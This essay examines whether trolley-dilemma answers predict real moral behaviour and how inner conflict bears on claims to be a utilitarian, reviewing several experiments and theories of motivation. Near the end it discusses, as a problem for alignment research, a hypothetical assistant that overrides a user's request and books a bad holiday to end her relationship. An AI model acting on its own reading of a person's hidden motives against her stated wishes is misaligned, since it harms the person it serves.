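The method assumes that a person decides by the outcome with probability U, and that when she doesn't, she rejects the harm with probability D, whatever the outcome would be. If the harm would do more good than damage, she rejects it only when she isn't deciding by the outcome, so h = (1 − U)D. If it would do less good than damage, deciding by the outcome also leads her to reject it, so n = U + (1 − U)D. Subtracting h from n gives U.

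Suppose Marta and Leo each accept half of the sacrifices that would save more lives, so an ordinary trolley questionnaire would give them the same score. Marta rejects all harms that outweigh their benefits, while Leo rejects only 60 per cent of them. Marta's U is 0.5 and her D is 1, so she pays close attention to outcomes and strongly dislikes causing harm. Leo's U is 0.1 and his D is about 0.56, so he accepts sacrifices mostly because he minds causing harm less than Marta does.

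When Conway's group separated the scores in this way, antisocial traits were associated with a lower D, not a higher U. Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, cite this work as evidence that utilitarian judgements also reflect prosocial motives. That seems right, and it counters the suggestion that people who accept sacrifices are simply callous. But a high U is far from utilitarianism, since nearly everyone thinks outcomes matter to some extent.

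### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict behaviour. They had 208 Ghent University students rate ten sacrificial dilemmas online. A week or two later, 192 of the students came to a laboratory one at a time and saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock when a twenty-second timer ran out, unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. The machine gave no shocks, but the students learned this only afterwards.

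Only 16 per cent let the five mice be harmed by not pressing the button. Of another 83 students who only read a description of the situation, 34 per cent said they would not press it. So people seem to have been more willing to harm the single mouse than they would have predicted.

Answers to the ten dilemmas predicted what students said about the imaginary mice, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 would mean no relation). For students who faced real cages, the odds ratio was 1.35, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41), and a Bayesian analysis favoured no relation by 5.6 to 1. However, students who had been more willing to accept sacrifices in the dilemmas had fewer doubts about the decision, felt less uncomfortable and, if they pressed the button, pressed it sooner.

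Students with more psychopathic traits had accepted more sacrifices in hypothetical dilemmas, as Kahane's group would expect, but they were no more likely to press the button. Bostyn and his colleagues concluded that those who pressed it acted out of genuine concern for the greater good. This is plausible given that more than four in five students pressed it, though wanting to spare five mice doesn't imply a commitment to maximising welfare.

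The journal published four commentaries, which make the null result look much weaker. Bostyn and his colleagues had asked students to rate the sacrifice and the refusal separately, and had entered both ratings into their analysis. Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other, because the students in the laboratory had to choose between the two options. With that change, the odds ratio rose to 1.56 (p = 0.077), and the Bayesian evidence for no relation disappeared. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied that the subtraction discards information and relies on assumptions about the two ratings that the data don't support. They added that even if there was a small effect, the dilemmas would still be of little use for predicting behaviour.

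Anthony Evans and Mark Brandt made a more basic criticism, that the study hadn't shown that the dilemmas predicted the imaginary choice better than the real one. The relation was statistically significant only for the imaginary choice, but when Evans and Brandt compared the two relations directly, the difference was not significant. Bostyn and Roets accepted the point, though they thought the study was too small for that comparison.

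They also argued that the real-life sample was large enough to reveal a relation as strong as the one for imaginary mice. But based on the published figures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the real choice is roughly 0.7 to 2.7, which includes both 1 and 2.14. Only about thirty students refused to press the button, so there wasn't much variation to predict. The students who imagined the mice had also just finished the ten dilemmas, whereas the others had a week or more to change their minds or forget their answers.

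Another problem is that many students suspected the mice would not get a shock. On average, students put the chance of this at 55 per cent. The results were the same without the twelve who were certain of it. Most students also reported a lot of discomfort, so they evidently took the situation seriously. Still, a student who thinks the danger is probably fake has less reason to act as she would if it were real.

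Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019), in *What Is the Right Question for Moral Psychology to Answer?*, argued that hypothetical dilemmas are worth studying even if they don't predict behaviour. Hardly anyone will ever have to redirect a trolley, but we constantly judge other people's decisions, and our answers to dilemmas reveal the standards we use. We also choose friends and decide whom to vote for using such judgements, so people have a reason to care how their answers sound. That might explain why the students who only imagined the mice were more reluctant to harm one. Kulveit's "verbal part" could serve the same purpose, if people state principles partly to show others what kind of person they are. None of the mouse experiments tested these ideas.

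### Two people or one

Some years later, the Ghent researchers ran a similar experiment with people and real shocks, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025), which covers two studies with 794 participants. According to Bostyn's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, participants first answered hypothetical dilemmas, including one about a general who can bomb a terrorist hideout but would also hit a nearby kindergarten. Two weeks later they came to the laboratory and found three volunteers with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the volunteers would get a painful but safe shock unless the participant walked up to the third, looked them in the eyes and pressed a button on their shoulder.

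According to the paper's abstract, the hypothetical answers "moderately" predicted what participants did, but Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". In one study the researchers varied whether participants had to approach the third volunteer or could act from a distance, and in the other they varied the volunteers' sex. Neither change made a significant difference.

After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again with the same three volunteers, and about a third switched. (*Beyond Hypotheticals*, an earlier version of the paper, put the figure at 35 per cent of 438 participants.) Bostyn says that a participant's first decision did not predict the second. Two-thirds of people could still have repeated their choice if one option was popular. For example, if 79 per cent of people redirected the shock each time and the two decisions were unrelated, about a third would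 switch by chance (2 × 0.79 × 0.21 ≈ 0.33).

Most people who switched did so to spread the pain more fairly. One said, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." The table shows the shocks each pair of decisions produces.

| First decision | Second decision | Shocks for each of the pair | Shocks for the third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Redirect | 0 | 2 | 2 |
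| Redirect | Leave | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Leave | Redirect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Leave | Leave | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A utilitarian should normally redirect the shock both times, and a deontologist who refuses to harm anyone should leave it both times. People who switched fit neither description, but they weren't necessarily inconsistent. Suppose a participant wants above all to keep the worst-off person's total as low as possible, and otherwise wants as few shocks as possible. The first time, the worst-off person will get one shock whatever she does, so she redirects it so that only one person is shocked. The second time, redirecting would give the third person a second shock, while leaving it would mean everyone had received one, so she leaves it. She ranked outcomes the same way both times, but if the researchers had recorded only "redirect" and "leave", she would seem to have switched from utilitarianism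 to deontology.

A utilitarian could also switch from redirecting the shock to leaving it, but only if she thought a second shock would hurt the third person more than first shocks would hurt the other two combined. That might be true if the shock were very painful or the volunteer were frightened. But someone who just felt bad about shocking the same person twice might also adopt this belief to justify her choice.

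Some participants gave other reasons that a score for utilitarianism or deontology would not reflect. One thought that the pair would suffer less because they had each other, while the third person "was already unlucky to be sitting alone". A utilitarian could accept this reason for leaving the shock where it was, because it concerns how much each person suffers. Another said that fate had decided who sat where, and reported not wanting to be responsible for choosing a victim. That is closer to deontology, although it could also be a way to avoid an unpleasant decision.

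### Other people's dollars

The Ghent studies measured hypothetical answers only a week or two before the real choice. For *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), the economist David Dickinson went back to people who had answered six hypothetical trolley problems online four or five years earlier, and 301 of them completed his Payoff-Trolley game. In the game, players could pull a lever to divert a trolley from the main track to a side track. The tracks held one-dollar bonuses belonging to other participants, who would lose any bonus the trolley hit. The player's own dollar was safe either way. Each player made fifteen decisions with zero, one, three or five bonuses on each track, knowing that the researcher might pick one decision at random and carry it out.

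Dickinson counted a player as utilitarian if she always destroyed the smaller number of bonuses. People who had been fully utilitarian in the old life-and-death dilemmas were 13 percentage points more likely than others to be fully utilitarian when destroying bonuses, after allowing for age, sex and several other characteristics. When he looked only at scenarios with money on both tracks, the difference fell to 7 points and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. The p-value was 0.058 even on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

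The smaller figure is more relevant, because the other scenarios involve no real dilemma. If there are three bonuses on the main track and none on the side track, pulling the lever saves three people's money and costs nobody anything, so a deontologist would also be happy to pull it.

Even when there was money on both tracks, most of the people who weren't fully utilitarian didn't behave like deontologists either. Going by the published percentages, 261 of the 301 players were fully utilitarian in these scenarios and 40 were not. But only 14 players ever left the lever alone when the main track held more money, as a strict rule against causing harm would require. So at least 26 of the 40 must have pulled the lever when that would destroy more bonuses than doing nothing, which neither theory recommends. They may have been careless, confused or spiteful.

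Dickinson's other results also suggest that attention mattered. Players who did better on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures how well people resist a tempting wrong answer, were more likely to make fully utilitarian choices with the dollars. More reflective people had been less likely to make such choices in the old hypothetical dilemmas. Careful thought seems to have led people to minimise losses of one dollar each, but to hesitate over whether to kill someone. The study is decent evidence that something about a person's answers persists for years, but much weaker evidence that a utilitarian value persists.

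### Six conflicts between ends and means

A stable utilitarian should choose the best outcome in many kinds of situation. In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024) tested 593 people, mostly students, on six tasks where getting the best outcome meant doing something that might seem wrong.

Their version of the trolley problem involved actual lives. The researchers had arranged a donation of 380 euros to treat five people with tuberculosis in one Indian state, which would save one life on average. Participants could redirect it to another state, where the researchers would triple the money and save three lives on average. Some participants knew that the choice was hypothetical, while others knew that there was a 10 per cent chance the researchers would carry it out. About a quarter of choices left the donation where it was, whether the stakes were real or not. (Some deontologists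 would probably be willing to redirect a donation, because it is much less like killing than pushing a man off a footbridge is.)

Four other tasks used smaller sums. When participants could simply choose between giving 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer and giving 2 euros to another participant, 93 per cent chose the charity. Bénabou and his colleagues then added complications:

- To secure the 15-euro donation, the participant had to lie to someone else about which option would pay them more.
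- She could donate 15 euros directly, or give 2 euros to another person who would then release a 20-euro donation. The researchers regarded this payment as a bribe.
- She had to submit the statement "I support the destruction of the environment" to trigger the donation.
- Other people's choices had already cancelled the donation, and she could either vote for it anyway or give 2 euros to somebody.

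In the last task, she guided a stick figure past a row of red traffic lights and lost eight cents for every second it took. The stated rule was to wait for green, but there was no penalty for walking through a red light.

The share of participants who chose the deontological option ranged from 20 per cent in the bribe task to 44 per cent in the task about the environment, but they were mostly different people each time. Participants' trolley choices had a small correlation with whether they would lie (0.16) and essentially none with their choices in the other tasks. So nearly half of the people who would redirect a donation to save more lives could refuse to press a button to lie about their own opinions, and the researchers could not tell in advance which people would refuse.

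The table compares the number of deontological choices people made with what we would expect if everyone had an independent one-in-three chance of making one in each task.

| Deontological choices out of six | Participants (%) | Expected by chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 |
| One | about 27 | 26 |
| Two or three | 50 | 55 |
| Four or more | 10 | 10 |

Participants made more deontological choices in some tasks than in others, so one in three is only a rough average, but the match is still very close. Some of the participants who always chose the best outcome may have been committed utilitarians, but we would expect about as many people to do so even if the sample contained no utilitarians.

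The participants weren't just answering carelessly. The researchers gave a separate group of 122 people versions of the tasks in which the best outcome didn't require anything objectionable, and 88 to 96 per cent chose it. The main participants also played six games in which they could keep or share money, and here they were fairly consistent. Those who gave more in one game tended to give more in the others, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.65. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because most of the sharing games recorded an exact amount of money, which carries more information than a choice between two options. But it suggests generosity is a more stable trait than being a utilitarian or a deontologist.

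Generous people were also no more or less likely to put ends before means. This fits the Oxford scale, which measures concern for others separately from willingness to harm, although lying and ignoring a traffic light are much milder than killing.

The lack of types is less surprising for deontology than for utilitarianism. Even a Kantian could have a firm rule against lying and see nothing wrong with walking a stick figure through a red light. If she refused to lie and then ignored the lights, she would be following her own rules, but the researchers would count one deontological choice and one consequentialist choice.

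A utilitarian has fewer ways to explain a mixed record. She might reasonably wait at the lights, since walking on only moves money from the researchers to herself. But the false statement was anonymous and its only effect was to send 15 euros to sick children, so she should have made it. If she refused because it felt disloyal to something she cared about, that loyalty was affecting her choice separately from anyone's welfare.

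### What weak prediction could mean

Even people with stable values would look somewhat erratic in these experiments, because one yes-or-no decision is a poor measure of a lasting attitude. A participant may be tired, misjudge how much a shock hurts, or feel nearly indifferent between the options. Psychologists often describe the effect of such noise with a formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

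The ten dilemmas in the mouse study had a high reliability of 0.86. If the reliability of a single real decision were 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as only about 0.25. So the connection between what people think and what they are generally disposed to do could be fairly strong, even though the link in the human shock experiment was modest. To find out, researchers would need to observe the same person in many real dilemmas, which is expensive and unpleasant for the volunteers.

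People may also be consistent in ways the researchers didn't score. In the shock experiment, some of the volunteers had already suffered when participants made their later decisions, whereas no important fact changed between decisions within one framing of the war dilemma. A participant who cares about sharing burdens fairly should respond to who has already suffered. She has at least two values, and her answer to an ordinary trolley problem would reveal only part of how she weighs them.

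The reasons people give afterwards are weak evidence of this kind of consistency, though. Almost any two decisions will fit some principle, and a participant who has just hurt somebody has a motive to find one. A better test would ask people beforehand how much they care about fairness over time, responsibility and the comfort of company, then check whether their answers predict who switches. If they did, the apparent inconsistency would come from the labels. If they didn't, we would have more reason to think that participants were acting on whichever consideration struck them at the time.

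Neither result would settle whether Kulveit is right about "hardcore utilitarians", because most of the people in these experiments had never claimed to be utilitarians. Accepting a sacrifice in a questionnaire doesn't commit anyone to maximising welfare everywhere, so a person who then lets two volunteers get a shock hasn't acted against a theory they professed. The philosophers in the 2018 studies by Conway's group are more relevant to his claim. Those who identified as utilitarians or consequentialists were especially likely to approve of sacrifices, so their professed theory did predict their judgements about cases, but the studies didn't test their choices with real shocks.

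An experiment could do that by having people who say that only welfare ultimately matters to them face the Ghent dilemma twice. Researchers could ask them in advance how much worse a second shock would be than a first. Someone who says "about the same" should redirect the shock to the third volunteer both times. If she redirects it only the first time, her discomfort at hurting the same person again may have overcome her principle, or she may care about fairness as well as welfare. Asking whether she regrets the second decision would help distinguish between these explanations.

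## Competing parts of human motivation

In Kulveit's picture, a verbal part of a person fights with other parts. A self-described utilitarian who can't bring herself to shock the same volunteer twice fits this picture only if she is in conflict with herself, rather than unsure or calmly weighing two values.

### Conflict, uncertainty and calm weighing

A person is in inner conflict when her motives pull her towards different actions and the losing motive keeps pulling after she has decided. She may put off what she decided to do, do it badly, or undo it the next day. Psychologists and therapists often call the sources of these pulls "parts", though they disagree about what a part is.

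Uncertainty can feel like inner conflict, but information ends it. Suppose Ines hesitates between the hospice and the mosquito nets because the hospice may have just received a large grant. If a phone call confirms the grant and she gives to the nets without further hesitation, she was only unsure.

She could also know all the facts, care about both causes, and give 100 euros to the hospice and 200 to the other. She would be sorry that the hospice gets less, but she wouldn't reopen the decision. Pavel is harder to classify. If working out how many nets the nurse's wages would have bought only makes him wistful, he has weighed two goods and accepted a loss. If he starts avoiding the charity's emails and quarrelling with the nurse about her hours, he is in conflict.

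### How often people feel conflict

In *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) measured conflict in ordinary life. They gave 208 people in and around Würzburg, Germany, a BlackBerry that beeped seven times a day for a week, and got usable data from 205. Nearly three-quarters were university students, and the average age was 25. At each beep, participants said whether they had felt a desire in the past half-hour. If so, they reported what it was for, how strong it was, whether they had tried to resist it or had acted on it, and how much it conflicted with their other goals.

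Participants reported 7,827 desires, most commonly for food, sleep and something to drink. They rated 47 per cent as conflicting at least mildly with another goal, and about 20 per cent as conflicting quite a lot or highly. They tried to resist 42 per cent. They acted on 17 per cent of the desires they tried to resist, compared with 70 per cent of the others.

The 47 per cent figure probably overstates inner conflict, because Hofmann and his colleagues counted any perceived reason not to act on a desire. Someone who wants a biscuit, remembers that dinner is in an hour and happily waits would have reported a conflict. The share of desires that people resisted may be a better measure, because resisting takes effort against a desire that the person still feels. Participants also rated the conflict after saying whether they had resisted, so some may have reported a conflict to make sense of what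 they had just done.

Few of these conflicts had much to do with moral theory. *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister, 2012) reports average conflict, on a scale from 0 to 4, of 1.69 for sleep, 0.84 for food and 0.37 for non-alcoholic drinks. A student who resists a nap in the library is opposing one of her own desires, but we learn little from this about how divided utilitarians are.

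The study does bear on Kulveit's suggestion that people with more inner conflict act less coherently. Participants were more likely to resist a desire when it conflicted with a goal, and resisting usually worked. Even when they resisted desires they had rated "irresistible", they gave in only about a quarter of the time. So someone can be in conflict several times a day and still mostly do what she has decided to do. (Heavy drinking was an exception. Very drunk participants felt more conflict, and their resistance made little difference to what they did.)

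People also differed in how much conflict they felt, for reasons that had little to do with how well they had organised their values. Those who scored high on a self-control questionnaire reported less conflict and resisted their desires less often. Independent raters also judged their desires to be less problematic, so they seem to have avoided temptation more than they fought it. People with a strong sense of entitlement reported less conflict as well, although the raters judged their desires to be, if anything, more problematic. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that entitled people take wanting something as reason enough to do it, which would mean that some people feel little conflict because they haven't noticed the reasons against what they want.

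Perfectionists reported more conflict than other people. Strict utilitarianism sets a standard that almost nobody meets, so someone who sincerely tried to live by it might also feel a lot of conflict. That conflict would be weak evidence that they lack utilitarian values.

### Ainslie's bargaining between successive selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *A Selectionist View of the Ego*, treats the will as a bargaining situation. The parties to the bargain are the same person at different times, each with the interests that are dominant at that moment. They come into conflict because of how people value future rewards. Ainslie's formula is:

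value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

The constant k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, and a woman can have either 50 euros or 100 euros three days later.

| When she compares them | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the 50 is due | 50 / 11 ≈ 4.5 | 100 / 14 ≈ 7.1 | 100 |
| Two days before | 50 / 3 ≈ 16.7 | 100 / 6 ≈ 16.7 | Neither |
| On the day | 50 / 1 = 50 | 100 / 4 = 25 | 50 |

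She plans to wait for the larger sum but changes her mind when the smaller one is close, although she has learned nothing new. This would not happen if each day of delay reduced a reward's value by the same percentage, which economists call exponential discounting. The three extra days would then always reduce the value of the 100 by the same proportion, so her preference would not change as the rewards got closer.

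If she foresees the change, she can try to prevent it. A man who means to give his bonus to the net charity, but knows he will want new headphones when it arrives, can schedule a transfer for payday. Without such a device, Ainslie thinks, people rely on precedent. He compares a person's successive choices to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all would do better if they all cooperated. Today's self would like to take the 50 and have later selves wait. But if she expects to do tomorrow whatever she does today, she is choosing a policy for later days as well as for today.

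Suppose she faces the same choice every day for fifteen days. At today's values, taking the 50 each time is worth about 165.9 and waiting each time is worth about 166.2, so she waits. With only fourteen days, she would take the 50 each time.

On this model, a moral principle could be useful even to someone whose values are no more unified than anybody else's. A rule like "I always give a tenth" sets a clear precedent, and she will notice if she breaks it. Ainslie adds that becoming consistent in this way has compulsive side effects. If every exception threatens the whole policy, a person may become afraid to make a sensible one. A utilitarian who feels that one expensive dinner would prove her a fraud might be in this position.

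Ainslie also thinks such resolve needn't take effort, unlike simply suppressing a desire. Massin and Gauchot (2021), in *Resolve is always effortful*, accept that resolve and suppression are different but argue that both take effort. They say the apparently effortless cases are habits that earlier resolve produced. If they are right, someone who gives a tenth every month without a struggle may no longer be bargaining with herself.

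When people value delayed money, their answers roughly follow Ainslie's formula, with value falling steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. But in *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) found nearly the same pattern when nobody had to wait. They asked 500 people to value both delayed payments and immediate payments described as a series of reductions, such as 50 dollars "shrunk" by 4 per cent twelve times (about 30.64 dollars). Participants undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. Their answers to these questions predicted their answers about real delays, with a correlation of 0.34. Much of the curve may therefore come from difficulty with the calculation. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports that the pattern reverses when people have to state an equivalent delay instead of an equivalent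 amount.

The evidence for the change of mind itself is stronger. Enke and colleagues found that errors of this kind do not distort estimates of present bias (a special preference for immediate rewards) when researchers delay both payments by the same amount, as in the worked example. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2024) had people divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared the choices they made two days ahead with those made when the work was imminent. Present bias was greater when the consequence was certain. People do seem to make plans they later want to escape, although this experiment doesn't show that they bargain with their future selves about them.

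Ainslie's model fits the man with the bonus much better than it fits Pavel. Pavel would choose the nurse a year ahead and again on the day the bill arrives. His two concerns pull on him at the same time, and they don't differ in delay.

### Kulveit's hierarchy of predictions

Kulveit's objection to Ngo relied on a theory in which the brain models the world at many levels of abstraction. Daniel Filan interviewed him about it in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. The first part of the theory, predictive processing, holds that the brain constantly predicts sensory input, and that its lower levels mostly pass upwards the differences between the predictions and the actual input. The second part, active inference, extends this to behaviour. If I predict that I will be holding a cup of tea but my hand is empty, I can remove the error by revising the prediction or picking up the cup.

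Nothing in the theory so far makes anyone want anything in particular, and Kulveit says such a system would by default try to make its surroundings more predictable. Supporters therefore add "fixed priors", predictions that experience can't revise. In Kulveit's example of staying warm, the fixed prior is a prediction about body temperature. A cold person can't remove the prediction error by coming to expect to be cold, and her learned expectations about clothing come to act as goals.

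In this model, a part is roughly a process that tracks some variable, such as hunger or social status, and prompts action when the variable is not in its expected state. Conflict arises when no available action would bring every variable to its expected state. Suppose Pavel expects himself to do the most good and expects his father to live in his own flat. Keeping the nurse on would violate the first expectation, and moving his father would violate the second.

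Kulveit's speculations about language suggest what he may mean by a "verbal part". He thinks people acquire a second, implicit model of the world through language, and that it can conflict with the one they build from their senses. He also suspects that much of what the conscious self does is explain a person's behaviour to others. Someone who spent her twenties among effective altruists might learn to describe herself as a utilitarian, and so form verbal expectations about her conduct that conflict with those she has learned in other ways.

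Kulveit says the first stage of the theory is now fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, but its extension to action is more disputed. He compares the state of the mathematics to quantum physics in the 1920s, when physicists had several formulations and did not know which were equivalent. Filan raised the more basic difficulty that a belief should change when it doesn't match the world, whereas the world should change when it doesn't match a desire. Somebody who wants a cup of tea won't be satisfied by looking at a picture of one, even though the picture would make her prediction of seeing a cup come true. Kulveit answers that the brain starts from a future state, such as holding the cup, and infers which muscle positions would most likely go with it.

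Even if that works, the theory can't predict what Pavel will do unless someone can measure the strength of his expectations before he chooses. Without that measurement, we can only redescribe his conflict afterwards, saying that his expectations about his father were stronger if he keeps the nurse on, or that his expectations about doing good were stronger if he dismisses her.

Ngo replied that the theory leaves out explicit moral reasoning, which may need an additional mechanism. For example, a student might read an argument about factory farming, look for a relevant difference between her dog and a pig, find none, and conclude that she should stop eating pork. Each step depends on what a sentence implies, and the conclusion may go against everything she has learned to expect about how she eats. Kulveit suspects that this is only prediction applied to language. If so, he still has to explain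 why a few people reorganise their lives around such conclusions while most keep eating as before. Ngo is right that this needs explaining, but he has not explained it either.

### The negotiating parts of Internal Family Systems

Internal Family Systems (IFS), a psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz founded in the 1980s, treats parts much more like people, each with its own beliefs, fears and way of protecting the person, often one learned in childhood. The therapist asks the patient to turn her attention to a part, find out what it is afraid of, and reassure any parts that object to her doing so. On this view, conflict arises because parts guard against different dangers and get in each other's way.

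Ngo has used this model in his writing about inner conflict. In one example, a person is torn between giving more to charity and spending more on holidays with friends. The wish to give may come partly from a fear that others will think her selfish, and the wish to travel from a fear of not seeming cool. Neither side will admit its fear, because doing so would help the other. Ngo thinks most such conflicts are between several emotional motives, one of which uses reasoning as a weapon. He suggests that when someone tells herself she is selfish unless she does as much good as she can, one part of her may again be attacking another. Kulveit says something very similar about hardcore utilitarians.

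It would also mean that the utilitarian's arguments could be valid even if the motive behind them was a fear of disapproval. We might then expect her to lose interest in the arguments if her friends did, whereas someone moved by the welfare of strangers would still have a reason to donate.

The clinical evidence for IFS is thin for such a popular therapy. *Internal Family Systems*, an article for the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, reports that 45,764 therapists on the Psychology Today website mentioned using it in April 2024, and that therapists apply it to many problems that treatment trials have not covered. In *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention*, Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues (2025) treated ten adults who had both post-traumatic stress disorder and a substance use disorder. The study had no comparison group and aimed mainly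 to find out whether the treatment was acceptable and practical. Patients in a study like this may improve simply because time passes or somebody pays attention to them.

A randomised trial can rule out such explanations more effectively. Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026) ran one for post-traumatic stress disorder, reported in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Group-Based Internal Family Systems Treatment*. But *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems* (Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues, 2026), a study of thirty patients by a team that included several of the trial's researchers, describes the group programme as having shown only "preliminary efficacy".

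Even excellent results would not establish that the mind contains parts of this kind. Patients might get better because they have learned to discuss shameful feelings calmly, and imagining the feelings as characters may just make that easier. Ngo isn't sure there is a clear line between listening to a part and inventing one. The therapy also makes it easy to explain away disagreement. In *Trauma's New Look*, the journalist Jess McAllen (2025) recounts telling Schwartz that she was sceptical of IFS. He asked her to focus on the scepticism, and the interview turned into a therapy session. Her doubt could have been correct even if it did come from a protective part.

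### Which part speaks for the person

Even if Kulveit is right that many self-described utilitarians have a verbal part that conflicts with the rest, we would still have to decide which side, if any, is the person. Practitioners of IFS believe that everyone has a calm and compassionate Self distinct from all the parts. Ainslie thinks there is no such separate authority, and that the ego emerges from an internal marketplace of interests.

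The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that a person can settle which of her competing desires are her own by taking sides. In his account, a desire is fully hers when she identifies with it wholeheartedly, which means she is settled in wanting it to move her and has no interest in changing this. He imagines a man who wants to congratulate an acquaintance on a success and notices that he also has a spiteful wish to hurt him. The man doesn't rank these wishes as he might rank a concert and a film. If the concert is sold out, he will go to the film, but if he misses the chance to congratulate his acquaintance, he won't hurt him as the next best thing. The man has completely rejected his spite, so Frankfurt regards it as external to him, even if he still feels it.

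So a wholehearted person can still be in conflict, as long as she herself is entirely on one side. If Pavel moved his father to the public care home, sent the nurse's wages to the net charity and had no doubts about it, Frankfurt could call him a utilitarian with a troublesome attachment, even though each visit pained him.

David Velleman objected in *Identification and Identity* (2002) that Frankfurt's ideal may be no more than suppression. He discusses Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father and treated the hatred as foreign to him. He was also torn about the woman he loved. Freud reports that he once moved a stone from the road in case her carriage hit it, decided that this was absurd, and went back to put it in the road again. Velleman thinks the man fell ill because he disowned his hatred, and that mixed feelings alone would not have made him ill. If he had accepted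 both feelings as his own, they might have moderated each other.

Frankfurt can reply that rejecting a desire is different from hiding it from oneself. The man in his example knows that he is spiteful. But people who suppress a feeling may also say, and believe, that they are settled, so Pavel's word is not enough. If he has suppressed his love for his father, we might expect it to show indirectly. He might visit less often because the visits upset him, despise colleagues who spend money on their parents, or lose his temper when somebody questions the figures for the nets. But if he can say that he loves his father, that he has decided the children matter more and that he hates the sacrifice this requires, he does not seem to have suppressed that love.

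Tyler Alterman's account of his years in effective altruism fits Velleman's objection, because his other wishes survived when he put helping others first. He might have called himself wholehearted at the time, but he would have been wrong. His case shows why we should be slow to believe someone who reports inner peace when her principle gives her a reason to claim it, though it doesn't show that every utilitarian has such a conflict.

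Another commenter on Ngo's post went further than Kulveit. He argued that a written set of principles is only a map of a person's values, that the values remain unchanged, and that someone who follows the principles against those values will probably feel bad. He thus treats unspoken motives as the real ones by default. But feeling bad is weak evidence that someone is acting against their values, since people also feel terrible when they give up smoking.

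One can just as well read the conflict the other way round, with the reflective part as the person and the rest as temptation. Hofmann and colleagues assume this reading when they call a desire that conflicts with a person's goals a temptation and her resistance to it self-control. This seems right for most of their cases, since few people think a student's real self is the one that wants to sleep through the seminar. It also seems right for Juliet, the egalitarian professor with a racial bias. We would not tell her to be true to herself by trusting her first impressions. By analogy, a utilitarian's favouritism towards her own family might be a bias she hasn't yet overcome, and some of her lapses might be ordinary weakness of will.

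This reading works best when the unspoken motive is brief and the person would be glad to lose it. Pavel's devotion to his father has lasted for decades, and he plans carefully around it. He would probably refuse a pill that ended it, whereas Juliet would take one for her bias. The motive a person endorses on reflection can also be the worse one. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and is ashamed when sympathy stops him. Hardly any readers think Huck's conscience was his real self, and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the case in 1974 to argue that sympathy can be a better guide than a person's principles.

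However, readers may judge Huck this way mainly because they share his sympathy and reject his principles. The psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe reported in 2014 that people tend to see the parts of someone that they themselves think are good as that person's "true self". When they described a man who was attracted to other men but believed that homosexuality was wrong, liberals were more likely than conservatives to see the attraction as part of his true self. Similarly, people who find utilitarianism repugnant may readily conclude that a utilitarian's verbal part isn't their true self, and people who admire the theory may be too quick to dismiss the utilitarian's other motives as temptation.

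Kulveit's remark therefore contains two claims that need separate support. The first is the psychological claim that a verbal part of these people conflicts with their other motives. The second is that they are therefore not really utilitarians, which does not follow, because a person can side with her verbal part. To find out whether she does, we could ask her to describe the attachment she overrides as sympathetically as she can, and to say what she would lose without it. If she does this honestly and still chooses the nets year after year, she has good reason to call the principle her own, even if the choice never becomes easy. She has more reason to doubt that it is her own if she can keep to it only by refusing to think about her father.

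## When a divided mind can be said to have one set of values

Conflicting motives can produce a single decision even if the person never sides with any of them. Every month, Pavel's devotion to his father and his concern for strangers lead to the same two payments, 1,500 euros to the nurse and 150 to the net charity. Perhaps those payments reveal what he values all things considered, and the conflict is just how he arrives at the decision. But a conflict can also end in something nobody values, as when two friends who can't agree on a film watch whatever is already on.

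In *The self-unalignment problem*, Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) offer a simple model of such a person. The person has several parts with different goals, a picture of the world that the parts share, and an aggregation rule that turns what the parts want into actions. They built the model to ask what an AI should align with when the people it serves are in conflict with themselves. They think "what the person wants" could mean what the rule produces, what the separate parts want, or what a better rule would produce. They count a rule as better if its result is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option would suit one part better without suiting another worse.

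On the first reading, Pavel wants to pay this nurse. On the second, he wants his father to be as comfortable as possible and as much money as possible to go to the nets. On the third, if another agency has an equally good nurse for 1,300 euros, he wants to switch and give the 200 euros he saves to the charity, even if he has never thought to look.

Kulveit and Hadshar see problems with all three. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to make her more productive at work. If the assistant does exactly what she asks, it might make her stop caring about her friends and family. If it acts on the separate motives behind her requests, it could do something worse. When she asks for a holiday with her partner, it might decide that she stays with him only because she is afraid of living alone, and book somewhere horrible so that they break up. A more efficient rule might also upset the existing balance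 between her motives, and it is unclear whether that balance should be kept.

Whether we should call the output of the rule her values depends a lot on what the rule is.

### Fixed weights

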